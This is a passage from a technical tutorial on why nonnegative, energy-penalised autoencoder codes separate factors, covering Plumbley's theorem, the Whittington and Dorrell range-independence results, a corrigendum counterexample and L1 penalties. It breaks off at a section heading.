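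By Plumbley's theorem, the outputs are never negative only if they are the factors themselves, possibly in a different order. If a square matrix has orthonormal rows and no negative entries, no two rows can have a nonzero entry in the same column. Each row therefore has exactly one nonzero entry, and the matrix only reorders the factors. Any other rotation has a negative entry, like the −0.6 in z₁ = 0.8s − 0.6p. Because the factors are independent and well grounded, s is sometimes close to zero while p is not, which makes z₁ negative.

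The L1 penalty on signed codes separated only factors that are near zero much of the time. The nonnegativity constraint requires them to be near zero only occasionally, so it can separate uniform factors between 0 and 1, but not between 1 and 2. If both factors range from 1 to 2, a rotation by 10 degrees gives a first unit of about 0.98s − 0.17p, which never falls below 0.64. The second unit is a weighted sum of the two factors and also stays positive, so the mixture satisfies the constraint.

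Pehlevan and colleagues note that the entries of A can be negative, so one feature can cancel another, as a shadow does in an image. In that respect the model is more general than NMF. Finding the rotation is also tractable. In *Blind Separation of Positive Sources by Globally Convergent Gradient Search*, Oja and Plumbley (2004) proved that a gradient method finds the factors.

Pehlevan and colleagues replaced the second step with a search for nonnegative outputs whose inner products, for every pair of samples, match those of the whitened data. A neural network can do this one sample at a time, using only information available at each connection. Their method requires only that the factors be uncorrelated, not independent, but proving that the solution is unique is hard. One necessary condition for uniqueness is that each factor is exactly zero in at least one sample, which closely resembles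 Plumbley's requirement.

### Nonnegative activity and nonnegative weights

NMF constrains both the activities and the weights, whereas Plumbley's method constrains only the activities. The difference matters for autoencoders. Take pictures x = s·d₁ + p·d₂ in which the factors and the patterns are all nonnegative, and write them in two other ways:

x = (s + p)·d₁ + p·(d₂ − d₁)

x = (s − p)·d₁ + p·(d₁ + d₂)

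In both versions, the first unit mixes the factors. The first version has nonnegative activities, but its second pattern is negative wherever d₁ is brighter than d₂. The second version has nonnegative patterns, but its first activity is negative whenever p exceeds s. Either constraint alone therefore allows one of these mixtures.

Smaragdis and Venkataramani (2016), in *A Neural Network Alternative to Non-Negative Audio Models*, found the first kind of mixture. Their data were a spectrogram, which records the strength of each frequency over time, of a piano playing five notes at four pitches. NMF with four patterns assigned one to each pitch. An autoencoder with nonnegative activities but unconstrained weights reconstructed the sound well, but its patterns had negative values that partly cancelled, and several units were active for each note. Adding an L1 activity penalty produced a code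 like NMF's. The comparison rests on one short recording and on inspecting plots. The notes also follow one another, so the pitches are close to being categories, which L1 can separate without nonnegativity.

*Deep Learning of Part-based Representation of Data Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Hosseini-Asl, Zurada and Nasraoui, 2016) introduced a nonnegativity-constrained autoencoder, in which the constraint applies to the weights. It adds a penalty of (α/2)w² for each negative weight w in the encoder and decoder, alongside the KL sparsity penalty described earlier. The units' activity is nonnegative even without this constraint, because their sigmoid activation always lies between 0 and 1.

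Hosseini-Asl and colleagues trained the network on handwritten digits with 196 latent units, and the units' weights came to resemble strokes and dots. The reconstruction error was 1.88, against 2.81 for NMF and 7.50 for a sparse autoencoder without the constraint. The unconstrained autoencoder also had weight decay on all its weights, whereas the constrained one penalised only negative weights. Its positive weights were free to grow, which may explain part of its lower error. They hoped to disentangle the hidden structure of the data, but handwritten digits come with no list of true factors. They measured sparseness, reconstruction error and classification accuracy instead.

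Ayinde and Zurada (2018), in *Deep Learning of Nonnegativity-Constrained Autoencoders for Enhanced Understanding of Data*, pointed out that many of the weights in this autoencoder stayed negative. Like an L2 penalty on activities, the squared penalty hardly pushes on values close to zero. Ayinde and Zurada added an L1 penalty on negative weights, which makes most of them nonnegative. *Audible Networks* (2025), which applies nonnegative autoencoders to sound, uses a simpler method that leaves no negative weights. It sets every negative weight to zero after initialisation and after each training step.

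These networks are closer to NMF than to a ReLU autoencoder. *On the Relation Between Autoencoders and Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2024) shows that one such network solves the same optimisation problem as convex NMF, a restricted version of NMF. On mutation data, the network had higher reconstruction errors than standard NMF. The decoder weights of a ReLU autoencoder can usually be positive or negative, so arguments that rely on parts being unable to cancel do not apply to it. Any tendency it has to separate factors must come from its nonnegative activities.

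### What a bias costs

Nonnegative activity alone does not stop an autoencoder from mixing factors, because its units can have biases. A large enough bias makes any bounded mixture nonnegative, and the decoder can subtract it. For example, if s and p lie between −1 and 1, 0.8s − 0.6p + 1.4 is never below zero. Plumbley's rotated outputs have no biases, so a mixture that goes negative cannot be shifted this way.

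Whittington and colleagues argue that mixed units need larger biases, and that larger biases increase the penalty on activity energy. The argument goes as follows for an affine code, in which every unit is a weighted sum of the factors plus a bias.

Let s and p be independent and uniform between −1 and 1, so each has mean 0 and variance 1/3. A unit that encodes only s needs a bias of 1 to stay nonnegative, because s can fall to −1. The mean of the resulting unit, s + 1, equals its bias. Its energy, or average square, is its variance plus its squared mean, which is 1/3 + 1 = 4/3. The unmixed code with units s + 1 and p + 1 therefore has energy 8/3.

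Rotating the code by 45 degrees gives the units (s + p)/√2 and (s − p)/√2. The first still has variance 1/3, but it reaches −√2 when s and p are both −1. Because s and p are independent, they can both be −1 at once, or at least come arbitrarily close. The first unit therefore needs a bias of √2 to stay nonnegative, which gives it an energy of 1/3 + 2 = 7/3. The second needs the same bias, so the total energy is 14/3.

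| Code | Bias of each unit | Total energy |
|---|---|---|
| Unmixed | 1 | 2.67 |
| Rotation with 0.8 and 0.6 | 1.40 | 4.59 |
| Rotation by 45 degrees | 1.41 | 4.67 |

Rotation preserves the sum of squares of a unit's weights, so 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. But the bias depends on the sum of their absolute values, and (0.8 + 0.6)² = 1.96. The square of a sum of positive numbers is larger than the sum of their squares, so any mixing raises the energy. For a rotation by θ, the total energy is 8/3 + 2|sin 2θ|. This has a kink at θ = 0, so even a slight rotation raises the energy in proportion to the angle.

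Separating the factors requires both the nonnegativity constraint and the energy penalty. If codes could be negative, the biases could be zero and the energy would be 2/3 at every angle. The penalty is needed because otherwise larger biases would not increase the loss. Together they separate the same uniform factors that the L1 penalty on signed codes mixed as thoroughly as possible. The results differ because the energy of an affine code depends on the factors only through their variance and extreme values, so whether the factors are concentrated near zero or near the edges of their range doesn't affect which rotation has the lowest energy. The factors must be bounded, however, because no finite bias can make an affine function of a Gaussian factor nonnegative.

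### The two theorems

Theorem 1 generalises the calculation. It assumes k independent factors e₁, …, eₖ, each with mean 0, variance σ² and extreme values −a and a. The code is affine, z = Me + b, and every unit is nonnegative. The unit variances sum to a fixed C > 0, which stops the code from shrinking to zero. Under these conditions, every code that minimises activity energy is disentangled, meaning each row of M has at most one nonzero entry.

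The proof takes three steps:

1. Unit j is a sum of terms Mⱼᵢeᵢ. Since the factors are independent, all these terms can reach their lowest values together, so the minimum of the sum is −aΣᵢ|Mⱼᵢ|. The bias must be at least aΣᵢ|Mⱼᵢ|, and anything more only adds energy.
2. The unit's energy is its variance plus its squared bias, σ²ΣᵢMⱼᵢ² + a²(Σᵢ|Mⱼᵢ|)². Multiplying out the square and adding up over the units gives

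   E‖z‖² = (σ² + a²) Σⱼᵢ Mⱼᵢ² + a² Σⱼ Σᵢ≠ₗ |Mⱼᵢ||Mⱼₗ|.

3. The total variance is σ²ΣⱼᵢMⱼᵢ² = C, so the first term is fixed at (1 + a²/σ²)C. The second term is never negative, and it is zero exactly when no unit has nonzero weights on two factors.

For the two uniform factors, C is 2/3 and the first term is 8/3. At 45 degrees the second term is 2, which brings the total to 14/3.

Theorem 1 does not ensure that the code represents every factor. A code that puts all its variance into one unit that follows e₁ and keeps every other unit at zero is also a minimum, and the proof uses it as an example. Theorem 2 rules out such codes by replacing the fixed variance with a requirement to reconstruct data.

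The data are now x = De, where the columns of D are orthogonal and of equal length. A linear decoder with a bias, x = Wz + c, must reconstruct the data exactly from an affine nonnegative code z, and the decoder's squared weights must sum to K. The codes with the lowest activity energy are again disentangled, and this time every factor has at least one unit.

Most of the new work in the proof is to show that a decoder with limited weights needs a code with enough variance. Let the columns of D have length 1. Exact reconstruction requires WM = D, so M cannot lose any factor. Let λ₁, …, λₖ be the singular values of M, the amounts by which it stretches k perpendicular directions. The squared entries of M then add up to Σλᵢ², and those of the smallest decoder that works add up to Σ1/λᵢ². The product of these two sums is at least k², by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, so

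Σⱼᵢ Mⱼᵢ² ≥ k²/K.

The energy is therefore at least (σ² + a²)k²/K plus the same mixing term as in Theorem 1. A code that stretches all directions equally and gives each unit only one factor has energy (σ² + a²)k²/K, and any code that mixes factors has more. For two uniform factors and K = 2, this minimum is again 8/3.

The exact reconstruction requirement keeps all the factors in the code. The fixed decoder norm prevents the model from shrinking the code and enlarging the decoder weights to compensate. Because the decoder's columns are orthogonal and equal in length, rotating the code does not change the size of the weights needed to read it, so the mixing term alone determines the outcome. If the patterns overlap, the weight penalty can favour mixing and may outweigh the penalty from the biases, as the next section explains. Whittington and colleagues show that the columns of a large random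 matrix are nearly orthogonal. Two random patterns of 4,096 pixels with mean zero typically have a cosine of only about 1/64, although patterns in real pictures need not behave like random ones. Assuming an affine code makes a bias the only way to avoid negative activity.

Training usually penalises the decoder's weights instead of fixing their norm. The conclusion still holds, because the code with the least energy is disentangled for every value of K, including the value that gives the lowest sum of energy and weight penalty.

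Neither theorem guarantees a compact code. Whittington and colleagues give the example of replacing one unit with four copies, each with half the activity and half the decoder weights, which leaves the reconstruction, the activity energy and the sum of squared weights unchanged. The optimal code is not sparse either. The unit s + 1 is uniform between 0 and 2 and is zero only at the bottom of its range, so a ReLU that produced it would never have to clip a negative input.

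### The missing assumption

Theorem 2, as Whittington and colleagues published it in 2023, is false because it does not assume an affine code. The corrigendum that fixed the decoder norm also adds this assumption, and Jacob Zavatone-Veth is thanked there for spotting the error. The published proof inverted the decoder to recover the code from the data, but if there are more units than factors, many codes give the same reconstruction. For example, if two units have opposite decoder columns, d and −d, raising both activities by the same amount leaves the reconstruction unchanged. The proof overlooked that this amount can vary with the input in any way, including nonlinearly.

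A network can use this freedom to avoid biases. It can represent a quantity u that takes both signs with a rectified pair of units, whose activities are u₊ = max(u, 0) and (−u)₊ = max(−u, 0). Both activities are nonnegative, and a decoder with opposite columns for the two units recovers u, because u₊ − (−u)₊ = u. At most one unit is active at a time, so their squared activities add up to u², which is the energy of a signed unit with no bias.

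The counterexample in the corrigendum applies this to a mixed code. It has two independent factors, uniform between −1 and 1, and four units. Rotate the factors by 45 degrees,

u = (s + p)/√2 and v = (s − p)/√2,

and let the units be u₊, v₊, (−u)₊ and (−v)₊. An input with s = 1 and p = 0.5, for example, has the code (1.06, 0.35, 0, 0). The decoder's squared weights add up to 4, and the reconstruction is exact. Every unit depends on both factors. Since rotation preserves squared length, the average energy is

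E[u² + v²] = E[s² + p²] = 2/3.

With K = 4, the bound from Theorem 2 puts the best affine code at 4/3. The mixed code needs only half as much.

No other nonnegative code with the same decoder norm can have lower average energy. For any input (s, p) and its mirror image (−s, −p), the decoder must map the difference between their codes to 2(s, p). Because the decoder's squared weights add up to 4, the squared distance between the two codes must average at least 4/3. The inner product of two nonnegative vectors is never negative, so this squared distance is at most the sum of the codes' squared lengths. Inputs and their mirror images have the same distribution, so the average energy must be at least half of 4/3, or 2/3.

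The unmixed rectified pairs s₊, (−s)₊, p₊ and (−p)₊ also have an expected sum of squared activations of E[s² + p²] = 2/3 and need the same decoder norm. The same is true for any other rotation. The table compares the two kinds of code, each scaled so the decoder's squared weights add up to 4.

| Code | Energy when unmixed | Energy at 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Affine | 4/3 | 7/3 |
| Rectified pairs | 2/3 | 2/3 |

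With rectified pairs, the activity energy is the same for the factors and their mixtures. As in a signed code, this rotation problem arises because, without biases, mixing the factors does not raise the energy.

Dorrell and colleagues show that whether splitting a variable between a pair of units saves energy depends on how sparse the variable is. Neuroscientists call such pairs ON and OFF cells, and they are common in the retina. When activity and weights both carry an L2 penalty, the quantity to compare is the energy multiplied by the sum of squared decoder weights. For a uniform factor between −1 and 1, this is 4/3 × 1 for a single unit with a bias and 1/3 × 2 for a pair, so splitting halves it. For a factor that is 0 nine times out of ten and 1 otherwise, a single unit needs no bias and the quantity is 0.1 × 1. A pair that splits the factor at its mean gives 0.09 × 2, which is nearly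 twice as much. The affine assumption is therefore most likely to fail for factors that are spread evenly around their mean.

This problem does not arise for categorical data. Whittington and colleagues prove a separate theorem for data in which exactly one of several equally likely categories is present. It assumes that the category patterns are orthogonal and equal in length and that the decoder has no bias. If the decoder norm is fixed, each unit in the nonnegative codes of least energy is active for at most one category. The theorem does not need to assume a linear code, because any code assigns one vector to each category, and those vectors can be the columns of a matrix. The proof resembles Plumbley's. For a given energy, the codes that need the smallest decoder weights have orthogonal vectors of equal length, and nonnegative vectors are orthogonal only if they share no active units.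 For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have the same energy as (1, 0) and (0, 1) but raise the sum of the decoder's squared weights from 2 to 3.1.

For factors that vary continuously, the proofs cover only affine codes. Linear networks always produce such codes, so the corrected theorems still apply to the linear simulations of Whittington and colleagues. A ReLU encoder can produce codes that are not affine. In the counterexample, u is a weighted sum of the pixels, so a single ReLU layer can compute u₊ and (−u)₊ exactly, using two units for each factor. An autoencoder with many more units than inputs has enough units for this. The corrigendum therefore describes the evidence for nonlinear codes as empirical.

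## When factors are not independent

The two theorems on nonnegative codes assume independent factors, and few real factors are independent. But the proofs use independence mainly to show that all the factors in a mixed unit can reach their lowest values together, which makes the unit's bias so large. *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the assumption with an exact condition on the data. The condition depends mostly on the factors' ranges, and even strongly correlated factors can satisfy it.

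### Cutting the corners off a square

Compare one mixed unit, which carries as + bp plus a bias, with two separate units that carry as and bp, each with its own bias. Let s and p be uncorrelated with mean 0. The mixed unit then has the same variance as the two separate units together, so the biases decide which option costs less energy. Mixing is cheaper if

B² < Bₛ² + Bₚ²,

where B is the bias of the mixed unit and Bₛ and Bₚ are those of the separate units. If as and bp reach their minimum values together, B equals Bₛ + Bₚ, and its square is larger than the sum of the two squares. If they never do, a smaller B is enough.

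For example, suppose s and p lie between −1 and 1, and |s + p| and |s − p| never exceed c, which cuts all four corners off their square equally. The units s + 1 and p + 1 still need biases of 1, and the squares of these biases add up to 2. After a 45-degree rotation, each unit needs a bias of c/√2, and the squares add up to c². Separation therefore stays optimal until c falls below √2, about 1.41.

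| Largest value of \|s + p\| | Share of the square removed | Squared biases, unmixed | Squared biases at 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 0% | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 1.70 | 4.5% | 2.00 | 2.89 |
| 1.41 | 17% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.30 | 24.5% | 2.00 | 1.69 |

A rotation of less than 45 degrees needs a smaller c to lower the penalty than a 45-degree rotation does. A rotation by θ gives each unit a bias of cos θ + (c − 1) sin θ, which is below 1 only if c − 1 is less than tan(θ/2). Between 0 and 45 degrees, tan(θ/2) is largest at 45 degrees, where it equals √2 − 1.

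### The general condition

Correlation also matters, because the variance of the mixed unit includes 2ab times the covariance of s and p. If the factors are positively correlated, a unit that subtracts one from the other varies less than two separate units do. For any number of factors, Dorrell and colleagues proved that the optimal affine code separates them when

(min w·s̄)² + Σⱼ≠ₖ wⱼwₖ⟨s̄ⱼs̄ₖ⟩ > Σⱼ (wⱼ min s̄ⱼ)²

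for every set of weights w with at least two nonzero entries. Here s̄ is the vector of factors with their means subtracted, the angle brackets denote an average over the data, and each factor has its sign chosen so that its minimum is no further from the mean than its maximum. The left side contains the squared bias of a mixed unit and the covariance terms, and the right side contains the squared biases of the separate units. If the inequality is reversed for even one set of weights, the optimal code mixes factors. The strength of the weight penalty doesn't matter here, because with orthogonal patterns that penalty favours separation too.

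The inequality holds however strongly the factors are correlated, as long as they are range-independent, meaning that every combination of their extreme values occurs. A mixed unit is then a sum of parts, one for each factor, and each part includes enough bias to be nonnegative by itself. Squaring the sum gives the squares of the parts plus their cross products. The cross products are never negative and are sometimes positive, so the mixed unit has more energy than the separate ones.

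Suppose s and p take only the values −1 and 1. They are equal in 98% of samples, and each of the two unequal combinations makes up 1%, so their correlation is 0.96. The mixed unit s − p + 2 has an energy of 4.08, slightly more than the total of 4 for the separate units s + 1 and p + 1. If we remove the 1% of samples in which s is −1 and p is 1, the mixed unit no longer needs a bias. It becomes s − p, with an energy of about 0.04, while the separate units still have a total energy of about 4.

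Dorrell and colleagues state the range condition for pairs of factors, but with three or more factors, every combination of all the factors' extreme values must occur. Let s and p be independent, each equally likely to be −1 or 1, and let r = sp. Any two of these three factors are independent and take all four combinations of values, but the three are never all −1 at once. The unit s + p + r therefore needs a bias of 1 instead of 3 to stay nonnegative. Its energy is 4, compared with 6 for three separate units, so the inequality fails.

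The condition can also be drawn. For two factors, let F be the 2 by 2 matrix with their squared minima on the diagonal and minus their covariance in the other two entries. The points y that satisfy yᵀF⁻¹y = 1 usually form an ellipse. The optimal code separates the factors if the convex hull of the data, the smallest convex shape that contains every data point, encloses this ellipse. For uncorrelated factors between −1 and 1, the ellipse is a circle of radius 1. Cutting the corners of the square until c = √2 leaves the regular octagon that just fits around this circle.

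A covariance of 0.2 tilts the ellipse towards the corners where the factors have opposite signs. Mixing then becomes advantageous once the largest |s + p| falls below 1.26 or the largest |s − p| falls below 1.55.

The picture fails if the covariance is greater than the product of the two minima, because the points then form an unbounded hyperbola. Dorrell and colleagues conclude that the optimal code must mix the features in such cases, but this contradicts their own inequality. For example, if two features take values 0 and 1, with each active in 10% of samples and both active in 5%, their covariance is 0.04 and the product of their minima is 0.01. All four combinations still occur, and the inequality holds for all weights. Two separate units have a total energy of 0.2, while a unit that adds the features has an energy of 0.3 and one that subtracts them has 1.1.

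### Combinations that never occur

Whether a missing combination leads to mixing depends on which combination is missing. Let s and p again be features with values 0 and 1, and suppose s occurs only with p, as "dog" occurs only with "animal". The unit p − s is then active when there is an animal but no dog, and it needs no bias. If s is active in 5% of samples and p in 10%, this unit has an energy of 0.05, while separate units for s and p have a total energy of 0.15. The optimal code therefore mixes the features at least partly. This resembles the feature absorption that L1 penalties can cause.

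If the features instead exclude each other and are each active in 10% of samples, a unit that adds them has an energy of 0.2, the same as two separate units together. The weight penalty then favours separation, in line with the theorem of Whittington and colleagues on categories. But if each feature is active in 40% of samples, a unit that responds when neither is present has an energy of 0.2, while the separate units together have 0.8, so the optimal code mixes the features.

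Dorrell and colleagues apply the range condition to differing results about grid cells, neurons in the entorhinal cortex that fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves around. Butler and colleagues (2019) found that rewards rotated the grid but the cells still encoded only position. Boccara and colleagues (2019) found that the grid warped towards the rewards, so the cells encoded position and reward together. Reward and position were statistically dependent in both experiments. Butler's group alternated fixed reward locations with periods of randomly placed rewards, so every combination of reward and position was possible, whereas Boccara's group kept the possible reward locations fixed for a whole day.

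To test this account, Dorrell and colleagues trained linear recurrent networks to output position and displacement from a reward. Each unit encoded only one of these variables as long as reward positions were random in some of the training rooms, but units encoded both once reward positions were fixed in every room. The simulation matches the recordings, but because the recordings came first, it explains known results rather than confirming a prediction.

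### Tests on trained networks

In the setting the theorem covers, its predictions closely match the results. Dorrell and colleagues built two datasets that differed by a single data point. With the point included, the convex hull enclosed the ellipse, and each unit in the optimal code followed one factor. Without it, the hull cut into the ellipse, and some units mixed factors. Across many other datasets, the inequality correctly predicted which would give separated codes, while a measure of the factors' statistical dependence did not.

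Factors can be uncorrelated and still mix, as in recurrent networks trained to output two cosine waves. If one wave has twice the frequency of the other, then s = cos t and p = cos 2t = 2s² − 1. Whenever s is −1 or 1, p is 1, so the data never reach two corners of the square. The unit s + p/4 needs a bias of 0.75, whose square is 0.56, while the squared biases of the separate units add up to 1.06. Trained networks did mix these two frequencies. They separated frequencies whose ratio was irrational, as well as frequencies in ratios such as 3 to 2, where the data trace a thin curve that still comes close enough to the corners.

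The theorem does not cover nonlinear codes, so Dorrell and colleagues tested whether the same trends appear in three nonlinear settings. They removed data from the corners of the factors' joint range, removed data from its centre, or correlated the factors without changing the range, and compared the effects at equal levels of statistical dependence. Their modularity score discounts information about a factor that a unit carries only because that factor is correlated with another.

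The simplest task, what-where regression, uses 9-by-9-pixel images with one pixel lit. A network with 25 ReLU units is trained to output which of nine regions contains the pixel and which of nine positions it occupies within that region. Cutting corners off the grid of combinations caused severe mixing, and the other two changes caused less. Even removing the grid's diagonals, including all four corner points, did not produce mixed units. The linear theory predicts this, because on a nine-by-nine grid scaled from −1 to 1, removing the corner points reduces the largest |s + p| only from 2 to 1.75.

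The second setting was a nonlinear autoencoder with three factors and six nonnegative latent units. Corner cutting again caused by far the most mixing. Six units are enough to give each factor a rectified pair, so theory did not guarantee separation even for independent factors, but the trained units did separate them. The mixing result is evidence that the trend extends beyond affine codes, although the network was small and received the factors themselves as input.

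Dorrell and colleagues found the same pattern in 12,288 images from Isaac3D, a realistic synthetic dataset, with six factors varying. But they used a quantised latent autoencoder, which restricts each unit to ten possible values and uses strong weight decay. This model has neither a nonnegativity constraint nor an activity penalty, so the result suggests that range matters for other methods too, but does not test the bias argument on images.

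### Patterns that overlap

The analysis so far assumes that the factors have orthogonal patterns in the data. Dorrell and colleagues extend it in *Convex Efficient Coding* to x = As, where A is any matrix with linearly independent columns. If the patterns of two factors overlap, the encoder and decoder can both use smaller weights when the factors' directions in the code also overlap. In a separated code those directions are orthogonal, because no unit responds to both factors. The weight penalty therefore favours mixing, so its strength now affects whether the factors separate.

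The same test works with a different matrix F. Take two uncorrelated factors between −1 and 1, with mean 0 and variance v, and let their patterns have length 1 and cosine ρ. If λ is the strength of the weight penalty relative to the activity penalty, the off-diagonal entry of F becomes

f = ρ(1 + v + 2λ/(1 − ρ²)).

If the corners are cut along straight lines, as before, separation is optimal as long as the square of the largest |s + p| exceeds 2(1 + f) and the square of the largest |s − p| exceeds 2(1 − f). For independent uniform factors, both squares are 4 and v is 1/3, so separation requires f to lie between −1 and 1, and outside that range the factors mix even though they are independent. The cosine can then be as large as 0.75 if the weight penalty is very weak, but only about 0.28 if λ is 1.

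Overlap can also restore separation. Suppose the data lack the corners where s and p have the same sign, so that |s + p| never exceeds 1.3, but keep the other two corners. The factors are still uncorrelated with variance 1/3. With orthogonal patterns the factors mix, because 1.3² is 1.69 and the test requires 2. If the patterns have a cosine of −0.2 and λ is small, f is −0.27, the requirement falls to 1.47, and separation is optimal. The missing corners favour a unit that adds the factors, but the weight penalty now favours units that subtract them, which offsets this. Dorrell and colleagues confirmed numerically that overlap can either prevent or restore separation, with one dataset whose factors separated only with orthogonal patterns and another whose factors separated only with overlapping patterns.

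They call the factors tightly scattered if the convex hull of the data encloses the set defined by F and touches its boundary only along the axes. The restriction on touching rules out ties between separated and mixed codes. Their theorem states that tight scattering is necessary and sufficient for every optimal code to be modular and to represent every factor, provided there are more latent units than factors. The problem with unbounded sets affects the claim of necessity here too. The test requires knowing the true factors and their patterns, so researchers can use it to explain why a method succeeded or failed on synthetic data, but not to certify a code learned from photographs.

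### Rare combinations and imperfect reconstruction

The theorems require perfect reconstruction, so the code must represent rare points as accurately as common ones. A combination found in 1% of the data, or in a single sample, can therefore determine the whole code. But a real autoencoder can have a large error on a rare point, because that error adds little to the average loss.

Dorrell and colleagues demonstrated this with data at the four corners of a square, where one corner had a probability of 1% and the others 33% each. The code reproduced all four points and separated the factors when the loss weighted reconstruction heavily, but mixed the factors when they reduced that weight. *Convex Efficient Coding* includes a version of the tight scattering theorem for this setting, in which F also depends on the strength of both penalties. In its numerical example, the same data give a separated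 code under weak regularisation and a mixed one under stronger regularisation. Increasing the activity penalty can therefore undo the separation it is supposed to encourage. In practice, the factors separate only if the extreme combinations are common enough that ignoring them would raise the reconstruction loss by more than it lowers the energy penalty.

### Asking for independent support

Others have made the range of the code a training target. In *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022), Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues start from the example of cows, which usually stand on grass but can stand on sand. They train for independent support, meaning that any value of one unit can occur with any value of another, however rarely. This is stricter than range independence, which concerns only the extreme values. Wang and Jordan had reached the same principle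 from a causal perspective in *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021), and *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (2022) also uses it.

The training penalty of Roth and colleagues takes a batch of codes and, for each pair of units, lists all the combinations of their values. For each combination, it measures the distance to the nearest pair of values that occurs in the batch. The largest of these distances is the penalty for that pair of units. Codes that form a rotated square would receive a large penalty, because the two units never reach their extremes together. The penalty covers only pairs because no realistic dataset contains every combination of many factors. It needs a reconstruction loss as well, since an encoder that maps every input to the same point would have a penalty of zero.

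Roth and colleagues added this penalty to a β-VAE, a variational autoencoder that more strongly encourages independent units. On Shapes3D, a dataset of simple rendered scenes, the median disentanglement score rose from 70.7 to 91.2 out of 100 when the training factors were uncorrelated, and from 38.0 to 63.5 when one factor was correlated with all the others. On MPI3D, a harder dataset, the median score with one factor correlated with all the others rose only from 11.8 to 16.1.

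The penalty therefore helps, but correlation still lowers the scores considerably, possibly because the correlated training data contain almost no extreme combinations. Roth and colleagues made the probability of a pair of factor values proportional to exp(−(z₁ − z₂)²/2σ²). In the experiments with correlated pairs, σ was 0.1, so for factors scaled from 0 to 1, opposite extremes are e⁻⁵⁰ times as likely as equal values. Such combinations are possible in principle, but in practice no dataset would include them.

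Independent support is also not enough to identify the factors of arbitrary nonlinear data. The scrambling function from the impossibility theorem maps the square of factor values onto itself, so the scrambled coordinates have independent support too. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on the built-in biases of encoder and decoder networks to find the right solution.

The orthogonality assumption of Simon and colleagues removes that reliance, but their theorem for dependent factors has its own range condition. They illustrate it with altitude and temperature, which are correlated in nature but can be separated because heated rooms exist on mountains. In their experiments with three, six and nine factors, normalizing flows (invertible networks trained to model the data's distribution) fitted the data well but failed to recover the factors without the orthogonality constraint. With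 the constraint, they recovered strongly dependent factors about as well as independent ones, as long as the data covered all combinations of factor values.

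## L1 and nonnegativity imposed together

The range conditions above concern nonnegative codes with an L2 activity penalty. Many sparse autoencoders instead combine a ReLU with an L1 penalty. When no unit can be negative, the L1 norm of a code is the sum of its activities, so the average penalty is the sum of the units' mean activities. Whether mixing raises that sum depends on how the code avoids negative values. It can add biases or use rectified pairs, or it may need neither because the factors are never negative. As before, the calculations below assume a penalty too weak to spoil the reconstruction.

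### Affine codes

If a nonnegative unit has activity a·s + b·p + B, where the factors s and p have mean 0, its mean activity is B. The L1 penalty of an affine code is therefore the sum of its biases, and the factors' variances and correlations do not affect it. If s and p range from −1 to 1 and are range-independent, the smallest possible bias is |a| + |b|, and the total penalty is the sum of the absolute weights that the units place on the factors. This penalty depends only on the factors' ranges, whereas on signed codes the shape of the distribution mattered, and L1 mixed uniform factors but separated Laplace ones.

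Now compare three codes for the same two factors:

- The rotated code has the units (s + p)/√2 + √2 and (s − p)/√2 + √2.
- The split code breaks each of these into single-factor units, which gives (s + 1)/√2 twice, (p + 1)/√2 once and (1 − p)/√2 once.
- The third code has one unit per factor, s + 1 and p + 1.

In all three, the squared weights on the factors sum to 2, as do the squared weights of the smallest decoder that works. Only the activity energies differ. The energies in the table are for uniform factors.

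| Code | Units | L1 penalty | Activity energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated by 45 degrees | 2 | 2.83 | 4.67 |
| Split | 4 | 2.83 | 2.67 |
| One unit per factor | 2 | 2.00 | 2.67 |

Splitting a mixed unit lowers the energy but leaves the L1 penalty unchanged, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. Merging the two units for s lowers the L1 penalty from 1.41 to 1 and leaves the energy unchanged.

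Dorrell and colleagues attach a caveat about L1 to their result on range independence. In an appendix, they extend the result to penalties that average the p-th power of each activity. For any p above 1, splitting a mixed unit lowers the penalty, so the optimal code separates range-independent factors. (The argument also covers factors that need several dimensions, such as an angle.) For L1, where p is 1, they guarantee only that the separated code is at least as good as any mixed one, and warn that some mixed codes might be equally good.

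Splitting a mixed unit leaves the loss unchanged, as the caveat says, but the resulting code can still be improved. Suppose a unit mixes s and p. At least one of these factors must also appear in another unit, because otherwise the decoder could not recover them separately. Splitting the mixed unit then leaves that factor with two units of its own, and merging those two lowers the L1 penalty without increasing the weight penalty. With orthogonal patterns and a squared weight penalty, every optimal affine code therefore gives each range-independent factor exactly one unit, and no mixed code is optimal.

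Missing combinations of s and p can still favor mixing. If the data lack the corners of the square, so that |s + p| and |s − p| never exceed c, the rotated code has a total bias of √2·c, while the separated code still has 2. The rotated code has the smaller total bias when c is below about 1.41, the same threshold as for the L2 penalty with uncorrelated factors.

### Duplicate units

The four half-strength copies that Whittington and colleagues described have twice the L1 penalty of the original unit, since 4 × ½ = 2. In general, replacing a unit with n copies at 1/√n of its strength multiplies the L1 penalty by √n but leaves the L2 penalty unchanged. L1 therefore favours compact codes.

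This preference depends on the squared weight penalty. If the decoder's columns have fixed length 1 instead, each of four copies needs only a quarter of the original unit's activity. The total L1 penalty stays the same, but the energy falls to a quarter, so an L2 penalty on the activity is lower for the copies.

Fixing the decoder's columns at length 1 helps separate factors whose patterns overlap. To rebuild a factor's pattern, the decoder adds up its columns, each multiplied by its unit's weight on that factor. The absolute weights must add up to at least the length of the pattern, and they reach that minimum only if every column used points along it. A unit that carries two factors cannot point along two different patterns, so the optimal affine code separates range-independent factors however much their patterns overlap, as long as no pattern is a combination of the others. For two patterns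 of length 1 with a cosine of 0.9, the absolute weights total 2.00 with separate units and 2.40 with units for the sum and the difference. Under the L2 penalties of the previous section, a cosine of about 0.28 could be enough to cause mixing.

*Convex Efficient Coding* modifies the L1 penalty by summing each unit's activity over the whole dataset, squaring the total, and then summing over units. For nonnegative codes, this penalty depends only on the inner products between the codes of different inputs, which makes the optimisation convex when there are at least as many units as data points. Dorrell and colleagues list sparse autoencoders among the problems this covers. However, the squaring removes ordinary L1's preference for compact codes. Four half-strength copies of a unit receive the same total penalty as the original unit, since 4 × (½)² = 1.

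### Rectified pairs

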